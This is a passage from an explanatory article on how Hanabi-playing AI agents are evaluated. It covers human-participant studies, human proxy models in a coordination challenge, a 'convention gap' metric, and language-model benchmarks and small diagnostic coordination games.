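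A standard pool makes results comparable, but partners' codes can still conflict. If one partner uses a white hint to mean "discard your first card" and another uses it to mean "play your second card", no fixed interpretation suits both, so the agent has to work out which code its partner uses. Nekoei and colleagues therefore favour few-shot coordination, in which agents get a small number of games to adapt. Bard and colleagues intended their ten sample games to serve a similar purpose. Adapting is difficult in practice. In *JaxAHT*'s miniature game, two methods that explicitly model the partner scored well below a standard learning agent that doesn't.

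## Testing agents with people and models of people

An agent that plays well with unfamiliar programs may still confuse a person. Researchers can test for this with live participants or with human proxies, which are agents trained on records of human games. Live participants can say whether they trusted the agent, but each session takes hours and every group is different. A proxy can play thousands of games with the same policy, but its scores are evidence about people only if it plays like them.

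### Twenty-nine people and two agents

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play two-player games with the hand-written SmartBot and with an Other-Play agent, whose training discourages arbitrary colour codes. Each person played a practice game and then three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The researchers varied the order of the agents. After every game, participants rated statements such as "I do not trust the agent" on a seven-point scale, and at the end they compared the two agents directly.

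The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), and people preferred SmartBot. They favoured it on seven of the eight final questions, including which agent they trusted more, which they understood better and which was the better player. They were divided only on which agent took more mental effort. Some participants found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on it; one said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

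Even the three participants who scored 24 in a game with Other-Play preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. One of them had scored 70 points in three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the ten less experienced ones did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard to do with an unpredictable partner.

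The evidence that the scores were similar is weaker than the evidence about preferences. Each agent played 87 games. Fukushima and colleagues analysed a larger set of games between people and AI agents, in which scores had a standard deviation of 8.5 points. With that much variation, 87 games per agent would give a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 3.6 points or more. The comparison could therefore have missed a two-point difference in either direction between Other-Play and the other agent.

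The study also had only one learned agent, so it can't show that people dislike learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study with 241 people and more agents. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning, which starts from the literal content of hints, received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. The team's score was again a poor predictor of which agents people liked.

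People's ratings of an agent as a partner are hard to compare between studies that use different questionnaires. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two standard questionnaires in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. The first measures how cooperative a partner seemed during a single task, and the second measures the feeling of being a team. In their Hanabi study, 94 people played with another person and with two artificial agents. Because the questionnaires have a version for human partners, a tester can compare an agent's ratings with those of a person.

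### What it costs to test with people

Siu and colleagues paid participants only $350 in total for their 2021 study, but each session took 1.5 to 2.5 hours. With a standard deviation of 8.5 points, detecting a true difference of one point would take about 1,130 games per agent. At three games per agent in each session, that would require about 380 people and 570 to 940 hours of sessions.

Researchers have therefore settled for small tests. When Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play with people in 2020, it averaged 15.8 points, against 9.2 for an ordinary self-play agent. Each person played one game with each agent, and the test used only two shuffles of the deck.

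People also change during a test. In the 2021 study, scores rose significantly between the first set of three games and the second. A researcher who brings the same people back to test another agent is pairing it with partners who have changed since the first test.

### Building a human proxy

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* replaces live participants with four proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. Its organisers collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. They trained each proxy in two stages.

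In the first stage, called behavioural cloning, a neural network with a memory of the game so far learned to predict the human player's next move. This method produced weak players, because a clone that makes an unusual move soon reaches positions that rarely occur in human games, where it makes worse mistakes.

In the second stage, the clone played 5 billion steps with copies of itself and learned from the score, using a version of PPO. To stop it from inventing its own code, the organisers penalised it for moving away from the original clone. Training minimised

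(1 − λ) × PPO loss + λ × distance from the clone

The distance measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on the proxy.

| Proxy | Clone's self-play score | Proxy's self-play score | Clone's zero-score games | Proxy's zero-score games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, first | 19.6 | 22.55 | 11.4% | 0.10% |
| Two players, second | 19.0 | 22.97 | 17.7% | 0.04% |
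| Three players, first | 5.2 | 20.88 | 75.8% | 0.34% |
| Three players, second | 7.3 | 21.21 | 66.0% | 0.20% |

The organisers then checked whether the proxies still played like people. In two-player games held out from both training stages, the proxies' first choice matched the human's move 63 percent of the time, and their top four choices included it 95 percent of the time. Three-player proxies matched only 43 or 44 percent of moves. In two-player games, when a hint token was available, people gave a hint on 47 percent of turns, and the two proxies on 45 and 48 percent.

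The organisers also went through one game move by move and found that the proxies followed the human players' conventions on 58 of 66 moves. Some of the errors looked like ones a person might make, such as confusing two similar conventions. Others are harder to explain, such as one proxy passing up a playable blue 3 three turns in a row, although an earlier hint indicated that it should play the card.

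The penalty for diverging from the clone was essential. In a separate experiment, an agent trained without it (λ = 0) scored higher than the clone in self-play but poorly when paired with the clone, and it matched only 33 percent of human moves. An agent trained with λ = 0.2 matched 63 percent, close to the clone's 67 percent.

### Access to the proxies

The organisers have released 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player human games for entrants to train on. The other games and the proxies are private, so entrants cannot train an agent with the partners it will be tested with.

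To enter, a team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single evaluation run. The agent then plays 1,000 two-player games and 1,000 three-player games through an online interface, which sends it only the information a player may see. It plays in every seat, and in three-player games it sometimes controls two of the three players. A public leaderboard lists the mean and median scores. Teams can also have their agent predict human moves in unseen games.

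### How the baselines scored

The organisers tested nine baselines, including "best response to a clone", Fictitious Co-Play and DeepSeek-R1. The first trains an agent with a behavioural clone as its partner. Fictitious Co-Play trains one with a population of 36 self-play agents, each saved at four stages of training. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, received the rules and the position, either alone or with a description of the human players' basic conventions.

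| Method | Two players: mean (median) | Three players: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 (22) | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-Play | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Clone improved with regularised learning | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Self-play with PPO | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
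| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| Behavioural clone | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| *For comparison: the proxies themselves* | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |
| *For comparison: best response to a clone of all the games* | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |

The two-player scores run from 2 to 21 points, so the test separates methods much better than self-play does. Scores between 0 and 25 can't have a standard deviation above 12.5, so the standard error is at most 0.40 for a 1,000-game average and at most 0.56 for the difference between two such averages. Off-Belief Learning's lead of 1.63 points over the best response is therefore at least 2.9 standard errors. Fictitious Co-Play and Other-Play, 0.10 points apart, are tied. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, and the organisers trained only one self-play agent and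 one Fictitious Co-Play agent.

Off-Belief Learning scores 4 points below the maximum of 25 but only 1.7 below the proxies' own average. That average is a more realistic target than 25, though not a strict limit, since a stronger partner might raise it. The gap is larger for three-player teams, where the best baseline scores 6.2 points below the proxies.

Off-Belief Learning used no human games but beat every method that used the released ones. The organisers conclude that researchers still lack a good way to learn from a small set of human games. The best response to a clone gained 3.2 points with two players and 6.9 with three when it could use all the games.

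DeepSeek-R1's results are the least certain, because it played only 100 games per condition. The organisers report that it outperformed all the other baselines with three players, but its lead was 0.59 points and the standard error of its average is probably about 1 point. With two players, its median score was 0, so it lost at least half its games even with the conventions in its prompt, and the remaining games must have averaged about 20 points or more. The three-player prompt printed in the paper mistakenly lists 3 hint tokens and 8 lives instead of 8 hint tokens and 3 lives, although the description of each position has the right numbers. The model dates from early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current language models can do.

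No later entries appear to have been published, which leaves the 2025 baselines as the scores to beat.

### Does a good score with a proxy mean people could play with the agent?

The proxies learned from games that all follow the H-Group conventions, a detailed system that hanab.live players publish and teach to each other. The organisers point out that players mix these conventions in different ways depending on their strength, so the games vary in style. But a beginner who has never read the conventions would interpret many hints differently from these players.

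The records also overrepresent games that went well. Their lowest score is 1, so they seem to exclude games that teams lost by running out of lives. The two-player games average 23.09 points, while a sample of completed games from the same site, not selected by score, averaged 18.5 under strict scoring. A proxy that learns from these records is therefore trained on few examples of how people play when a team is heading for defeat.

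An agent might also exploit a proxy's habits, as k-level agents did when they trained with one fixed partner. The challenge's single evaluation run makes it difficult to train against the proxies, but Fukushima and colleagues downloaded the 1,500 most recent two-player games from hanab.live through its public interface. An entrant could gather many more, train a clone on them and train the agent with that clone instead of the proxies. The limit on human data therefore depends partly on entrants' honesty.

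The baselines also show that an agent can score well with the proxies without playing much like a person. In two-player games, best-response agents trained on the released games matched only 25 percent of human moves, while plain clones matched 46 percent. But the best-response agents averaged 19.41 with the proxies, and the clones averaged 2.12. A tester therefore can't use move prediction in place of games, and the proxies' own prediction rates are limited evidence that they behave like human partners. The results don't prove that the best-response agents exploit the proxies, because a good partner need not imitate people.

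Only games with people can settle the matter, and the organisers leave these to future work. An experiment could pair several of the baselines with hanab.live players and beginners, and test whether the agents rank in the same order as they do with the proxies. One result so far suggests the rankings may agree. Off-Belief Learning leads the two-player table, and its agents were also among those that Siu and colleagues' 241 participants rated highest for teamwork. Until someone makes the full comparison, a high score is evidence only that an agent can play with imitations of trained H-Group players. A tester can use the proxies to narrow a long list of agents, then try the best few with the kind of people the agents are meant for.

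### The convention gap

A score doesn't show whether players understood more from a hint than its literal content. Fukushima and colleagues measure this by looking at each card a player tries to play. They calculate the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of past hints and the cards the player can see. Averaged over many plays,

convention gap = predicted failure rate − observed failure rate

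Suppose hints have established that a card is red or blue and that it is a 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3. The player can also see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. That leaves eight cards it could be:

- Playable: one red 2 and two blue 4s
- Not playable: one each of the red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5

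The literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5 percent. If players in such positions failed only 20 percent of the time, the gap would be 42.5 percentage points. (The other cards in this hand have no hints on them. When they do, the calculation covers the whole hand at once.)

Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player uses only information from the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. They confirmed this in simulations with such partners, where the gap was −0.01 points over about two million plays, and then measured real games.

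| Who played the cards | Plays | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The agents' figure is close to zero largely because they took few risks. In 82 percent of their plays, the card was certain to fit, so no gap was possible. The figure also does not apply to AI agents in general. Off-Belief Learning agents had gaps of 1.6 points at the first level of training, where they read hints almost literally, and 21.7 points at the fifth.

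People's results depended heavily on their AI partner. In an earlier study, people played with three agents. Full and Intentional chose hints according to what they wanted the person to do, while Outer gave whatever information the person lacked. The cards people played had a similar literal risk with all three agents, between 38 and 41 percent, but the plays failed 14.4 percent of the time with Full, 17.6 percent with Intentional and 34.4 percent with Outer. All 22 people who played at least three games with each of Full and Outer had a larger gap between literal risk and failure rate with Full.

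When people played a card that no hint had pointed to, they failed 22 percent of the time with human partners and 84 percent of the time with AI partners. Predictions based on the hints' literal meaning were 69 and 72 percent, respectively. The habit of looking for implied signals may have misled people when the agent intended none, but these failure rates alone can't establish the reason.

### What a larger gap doesn't mean

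A larger gap doesn't by itself mean better cooperation. People had the largest gap, 24.1 points, with Full, but their highest average score with Intentional. The most advanced Off-Belief Learning agent averages 24.16 points with itself, well above the human pairs' 18.5, but has a smaller gap. An agent that plays only safe cards has a gap of zero no matter how well it understands its partner.

A positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards also produces one. In one simulation, a program that always played the hinted card had a gap of 15.5 points with such a partner.

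The difference between 26.2 and 16.4 is also hard to attribute to the partners alone. The games between humans came from hanab.live, and the others came from a separate experiment in which two of the 228 participants made 53 percent of the human plays. Counting every participant equally lowers the gap for those games to 14.6 points.

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) repeated the measurement on the challenge's 1,858 released two-player games and found a gap of 27.6 points. The gap varied between situations in almost the same way as in the first set of human games, with a correlation of 0.97. Both sets come from the same website, so the agreement shows consistent play only within that site's community.

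They also found a human convention that Off-Belief Learning agents hardly use. People sometimes give a hint about one card to tell their partner to play a different one. In the released games, plays that followed such a hint had a gap of 49 points for colour hints and 40 for rank hints. For the most advanced Off-Belief Learning agent, the figures were 14 and 10. These plays make up only about 2 percent of all plays in the released games, so an agent that can't read such hints may lose few points. Off-Belief Learning leads the challenge's two-player table without having mastered them.

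## Testing language models on Hanabi

A general language model can play Hanabi without training games. It receives the rules and the current position as text and answers with a move. The best specialised agents all average around 24.6 points with two players. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, however, the averages of 17 language models ranged from below 10 to about 18. For these models, the standard game is still hard enough to separate strong players from weak ones.

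Specialised agents score higher than language models largely because they settle on a shared code over millions of practice games. Copies of a language model have never practised together, so each has to guess how another will read a hint. This makes a test with the same model in every seat somewhat like zero-shot coordination, even though it counts as self-play. The model may also have to remember old hints and work out what they rule out, which the software usually does for a specialised agent.

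### Three prompts

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* uses three prompts, named after characters in the Sherlock Holmes stories, that differ in how much of this work they leave to the model.

| What the model receives | Watson | Sherlock | Mycroft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and ranks that hints have named on its own cards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What hints have ruled out | No | Yes | No |
| What teammates know about their cards | Yes | Yes | No |
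| Its own notes from its previous turn | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a player holds a yellow 5 and a red 1, and a teammate says "red". The Watson prompt then lists the second card as red, and the Sherlock prompt also shows that the first card is not red. The Sherlock prompt adds strategy advice, the number of copies of each card and an instruction to calculate probabilities. The model still has to use the discard pile itself to narrow down what each card could be.

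Mycroft is closest to how people play. On each turn, the model sees its previous position, move and reasoning, along with its notes on what every player knows. It then updates the notes, which includes renumbering the cards after someone plays or discards. Two players' notes about a third player's hand may disagree.

Each model played ten games at each team size from two to five, using the same ten shuffles as the other models. All 17 models played under Watson and Sherlock, and four of the strongest also played under Mycroft. Teams that lost their third life kept their points.

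### Scores by model and prompt

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally averaged more than 13 points, while other models averaged less than 10. Under Watson, OpenAI's o3 led with two, three and four players, and DeepSeek-R1 led by 0.9 points with five. Under Sherlock, xAI's Grok-3-mini had the highest averages with three players (18.0) and four (17.4). It was 0.5 points behind o3 with two players, and 0.2 behind o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with five.

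The next table shows how the prompt changed the average over all team sizes.

| Model | From Watson to Sherlock | From Sherlock to Mycroft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.4 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.9 | −3.7 |
| Grok-3-mini | about +2.5 | −2.1 |
| o4-mini | +0.6 | −3.7 |
| o3 | not stated | −1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 family (no extended reasoning) | −2.4 | not tested |
| Grok-3 (no extended reasoning) | −3.9 | not tested |
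| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (no extended reasoning) | −4.1 | not tested |

The extra help in Sherlock lowered the scores of nearly all the models without extended reasoning. They could follow a simple instruction such as "always play the safe move", but they made more mistakes when they also had to calculate probabilities, and many lost their life tokens sooner. The exception was Mistral Medium 3, which seemed to have little prior knowledge of Hanabi and so benefited from the added explanation.

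Keeping its own notes under Mycroft lowered o4-mini's average score to 11.3, about three points below its average under Watson, where it had no memory but the software listed what hints had told each player. An error in the notes can carry over to later turns. When the researchers had another copy of o4-mini grade the notes against the true record, o4-mini's notes scored 0.25 out of 1 and Grok-3-mini's scored 0.46.

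Ten games are too few to rank models that score close together. If single-game scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error is 0.95 for a ten-game average and 1.3 for the difference between two such averages. Leads of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 points are then well within the margin of error, although using the same shuffles may narrow it somewhat. The changes in the table are more reliable because each average covers 40 games. With the same standard deviation, a drop of 3.7 points is more than five standard errors, but o3's drop of 1.2 is less than two.

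### Compared with 80,699 human games

The researchers also collected 80,699 scores from BoardGameGeek, a website where hobbyists log their games. At each team size, about three quarters of the human games scored higher than the best model's average under Sherlock.

This is a useful reference point, but the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. People choose which games to log and may be more likely to log good ones. Groups may also differ in how they score a game after losing the third life. People averaged 18.5 in the sample of two-player games from hanab.live, which used strict scoring, so a language model that averaged 18 under lenient scoring would not necessarily play as well as they did.

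### Choices that change the score

**Help with deduction.** Grok-3-mini played ten games with each of several prompts, all on the same five-player shuffle. It averaged 12.2 points with Watson and 16.1 with Sherlock. One Watson game ended with 3 points, and without it the Watson average would have been 13.2. A prompt from SPIN-Bench, an earlier set of strategy games for language models, averaged 14.5, or 15.4 without its list of possible cards. The list may not have helped, though the 0.9-point difference could easily be chance.

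Scores can differ even more between studies. SPIN-Bench reports about 6 points for DeepSeek-R1 with two players, while *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* reports 14.2 with a simple prompt. SPIN-Bench did not publish its number of games or its shuffles, so the gap is hard to explain.

Lenient scoring favours models that take risks. Gemini 2.5 Pro played aggressively until it had lost two lives and then became careful, but it sometimes lost the third anyway. Grok-3-mini consistently avoided losing lives. The specialised agents' records use strict scoring, so comparing them with the language models' lenient scores understates the gap between the two groups.

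GPT-4o sometimes chose an illegal move even though the prompts list every legal one. Models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families sometimes answered in the wrong format. The researchers advise asking again until the model gives a valid answer, or resuming the game from the last valid move. This keeps formatting errors from ruining a game, but it also hides a weakness that would matter in practical use, so testers should report how often models give invalid answers. Some legal moves also showed a poor grasp of the rules. One model played a green 5 on a stack that had reached 2, expecting to gain three points.

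A small model that the researchers trained on Hanabi read and wrote about 7,300 tokens (word fragments) per turn under Sherlock and 11,600 under Mycroft. A 60-turn game takes about 440,000 tokens under Sherlock and 700,000 under Mycroft. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, a Sherlock game would cost $2.20. At that price, playing 1,000 games for every combination of 17 models, four team sizes and two prompts would cost about $300,000, while playing ten games for each would cost about $3,000. Large models may well cost more per game.

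Using more compute on each move does not always help. When Grok-3-mini generated five answers per turn and chose among them, its average score rose by about 1.5 points under Watson with three to five players, but by only 0.1 under Sherlock, where the five answers were often nearly the same.

Language models have probably read some of the conventions that Hanabi players publish online. The researchers argue that their models were not just recalling memorised solutions, because the reasoning models scored above 13 with the bare Watson prompt and could play at every team size. This does not rule out help from guides, which teach principles that apply at any team size. Knowing published conventions is not cheating, since people learn from guides too, but it makes a good score weak evidence that a model can invent a convention or work one out for itself.

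Training on the test games themselves would be a more serious problem. The researchers have released 1,520 game records, including games played with the ten shuffles in their benchmark. Future models may train on those records, so anyone repeating the test should use new shuffles. The researchers used new shuffles when they tested a model they had trained on the records.

### Training a small model on the records

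That model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters and averaged about 4.8 points under Sherlock before training. Its first move in one game shows how poorly it understood the rules. All the stacks were empty, and its partner held two 1s. The model concluded that no card could be played because no stack had been started, and that hints were redundant because its partner already knew its own cards. It then gave a hint about the partner's 3s instead of the 1s.

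The researchers first trained the model to imitate o3 and Grok-3-mini. It learned to point out 1s at the start, and its average score rose by about one point. With four or five players, it sometimes became overconfident and lost all its lives early. The test had only 20 games, five per team size, so a gain of one point could be due to chance. When the researchers left out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, the gain shrank to 0.6 points.

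Reinforcement learning worked much better. While playing, o3 had rated every legal move from −1 to 1, and the small model earned a reward for choosing highly rated moves. After training on ratings from 160 games, it averaged 12.3 points under Sherlock and 8.3 under Mycroft, up from 1.7. Its Sherlock score was 4.2 points above GPT-4.1's and about 3 below o4-mini's.

The ratings probably limit how far this method can go, because o3 was an imperfect player and rated the moves without seeing its own cards. The researchers suggest letting the rating model see the hidden hand.

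Training also helped in a different cooperative game, in which ten players must make guesses that add up to a hidden number without seeing each other's guesses. The model's win rate rose from 61 to 73 percent over 200 games, and from 60.5 to 71.5 percent in a repeat.

### Smaller games for finding the cause of a failure

An average score of 15 out of 25 does not show why a model lost the other ten points. It may have forgotten a hint, miscounted the discards, planned badly or misunderstood its partner. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, a November 2026 paper by researchers at Oxford, argues that full Hanabi mixes the skills involved too thoroughly for an analyst to tell which one failed. Diagnosing a failure would require reconstructing what each player believed over dozens of turns.

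Other researchers took away hint tokens, which can spread out the scores of agents that play almost perfectly. Language models' scores are already spread out but still need explaining, so the Oxford researchers took the opposite approach and used nine small games that each isolate one coordination problem. They count a game as a failure if its score is at or below a set threshold. In these results, the same model played both roles, for 50 or 100 games.

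| Game | Task | Grok 4.1 Fast failures | GPT-5.2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | Signal which animal is behind a wall, or pay to reveal it | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Build a signalling code over ten rounds | 4% | 16% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions with permuted signals | Do the same without knowing which signal each button sends | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card when only one code is best | 23% | 10% |
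| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a card when two codes are equally good | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that breaks if both players stay on it too long | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel that has room for one in the middle | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | Choose matching cells in a payoff table without communicating | 34% | 22% |
| Permuted Levers | Find the same lever over ten rounds | 2% | 2% |

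In Cat & Dog, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs 10. Alice can turn on a light for free, but the players have not agreed what the light means. She can also remove the wall for 5 points, so that Bob sees the animal and the pair is sure to finish with 5. (Either player can also end the game for a point or less.)

If p is the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice intends and he then guesses, signalling earns on average

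10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. With two equally natural codes, p is about 0.5, so Alice should remove the wall. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither code was inherently better but still used the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "dog" as the natural meaning.

Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5 percent of the time, down from about 75 percent, apparently relying on its copy to choose the same code. But the models did not choose codes consistently enough for this to work.

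Language models can infer a partner's intentions when there is a contextual clue. In another game, one player shows a card to indicate which of the partner's cards is the target. Four models always chose the hint that people would choose in three kinds of situation, and did so 94 percent of the time in the hardest kind.

### Hanabi with nine points

The Oxford researchers also tested whether the same failures occur in a game closer to Hanabi, using a reduced version with three colours and three ranks. The maximum score is 9, and the team has three hint tokens and one life. The researchers paired different models for ten games each. The models scored well below a specialised agent's 7.7 points, and most failures occurred because only one player was following a convention.

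In one game, the team had already played the yellow 1. GPT-5.2 held another yellow 1, now useless, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1. It had also just drawn a playable red 1. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out the 1s to draw attention to the new card. But GPT-5.2 followed the Good Touch Principle, a Hanabi convention that players give hints only about cards the team will eventually play. It concluded that both 1s were playable and played the older one. The team lost its only life and scored 0.

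The cause is easy to find here because the game had lasted only three turns and both models had written down their reasons. In full Hanabi, the team would have lost one of its three lives for the same mistake and might still have scored 15. This may help explain why mixed teams looked better in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. When Grok-3-mini replaced one of five o4-mini players under Mycroft, the average score rose by about 1.7 points. When the scoring tolerates some mistakes, a stronger player can raise the team's score even if its partners misread some of its hints.

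Small games have a weakness too, since a fix that works in one may not work elsewhere. The Oxford researchers wrote a short instruction telling models to avoid arbitrary conventions. With it, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 scored the safe 5 points in every game of Cat & Dog. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, however, their averages fell from 96 and 83 to 50, because they kept accepting a penalty to reveal the answer when they could have built a code. The instruction did not improve scores in the reduced Hanabi either. Good Hanabi players rely on conventions, so a model that avoids them may be left with little more than the literal meaning of hints.

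The Oxford researchers accept that doing well in their small games is necessary but not sufficient for good coordination in practice. The models' failure rates also do not show whether a model reasoned poorly about its partner or failed to notice that no convention existed. Still, the games are cheap to run; all the experiments in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* together cost about $1,000 in model fees.

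### Are newer models approaching 25?

No full-game Hanabi scores appear to have been published for models released in the second half of 2026, so it is not known whether they are approaching 25. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* tested 17 models, the same number as its 2025 workshop version, *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?*. Scores of 15 to 18 therefore come from an earlier generation and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

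The Oxford researchers tested some newer models on Cat & Dog. At their highest reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5 made the safe choice of removing the wall 74 percent of the time, Grok 4.5 49 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 11 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2, so greater general ability does not guarantee better coordination with a stranger.

That result is weak evidence of how copies of one model would do at full Hanabi, where better memory and card counting could raise the score considerably. Anyone who runs the test should also state whether the models may write and run programs. A model that can do so could keep an exact record of every hint or program the published hat-guessing code. If every copy used that code, a five-player team could average more than 24.9 points without interpreting any ambiguous hints.
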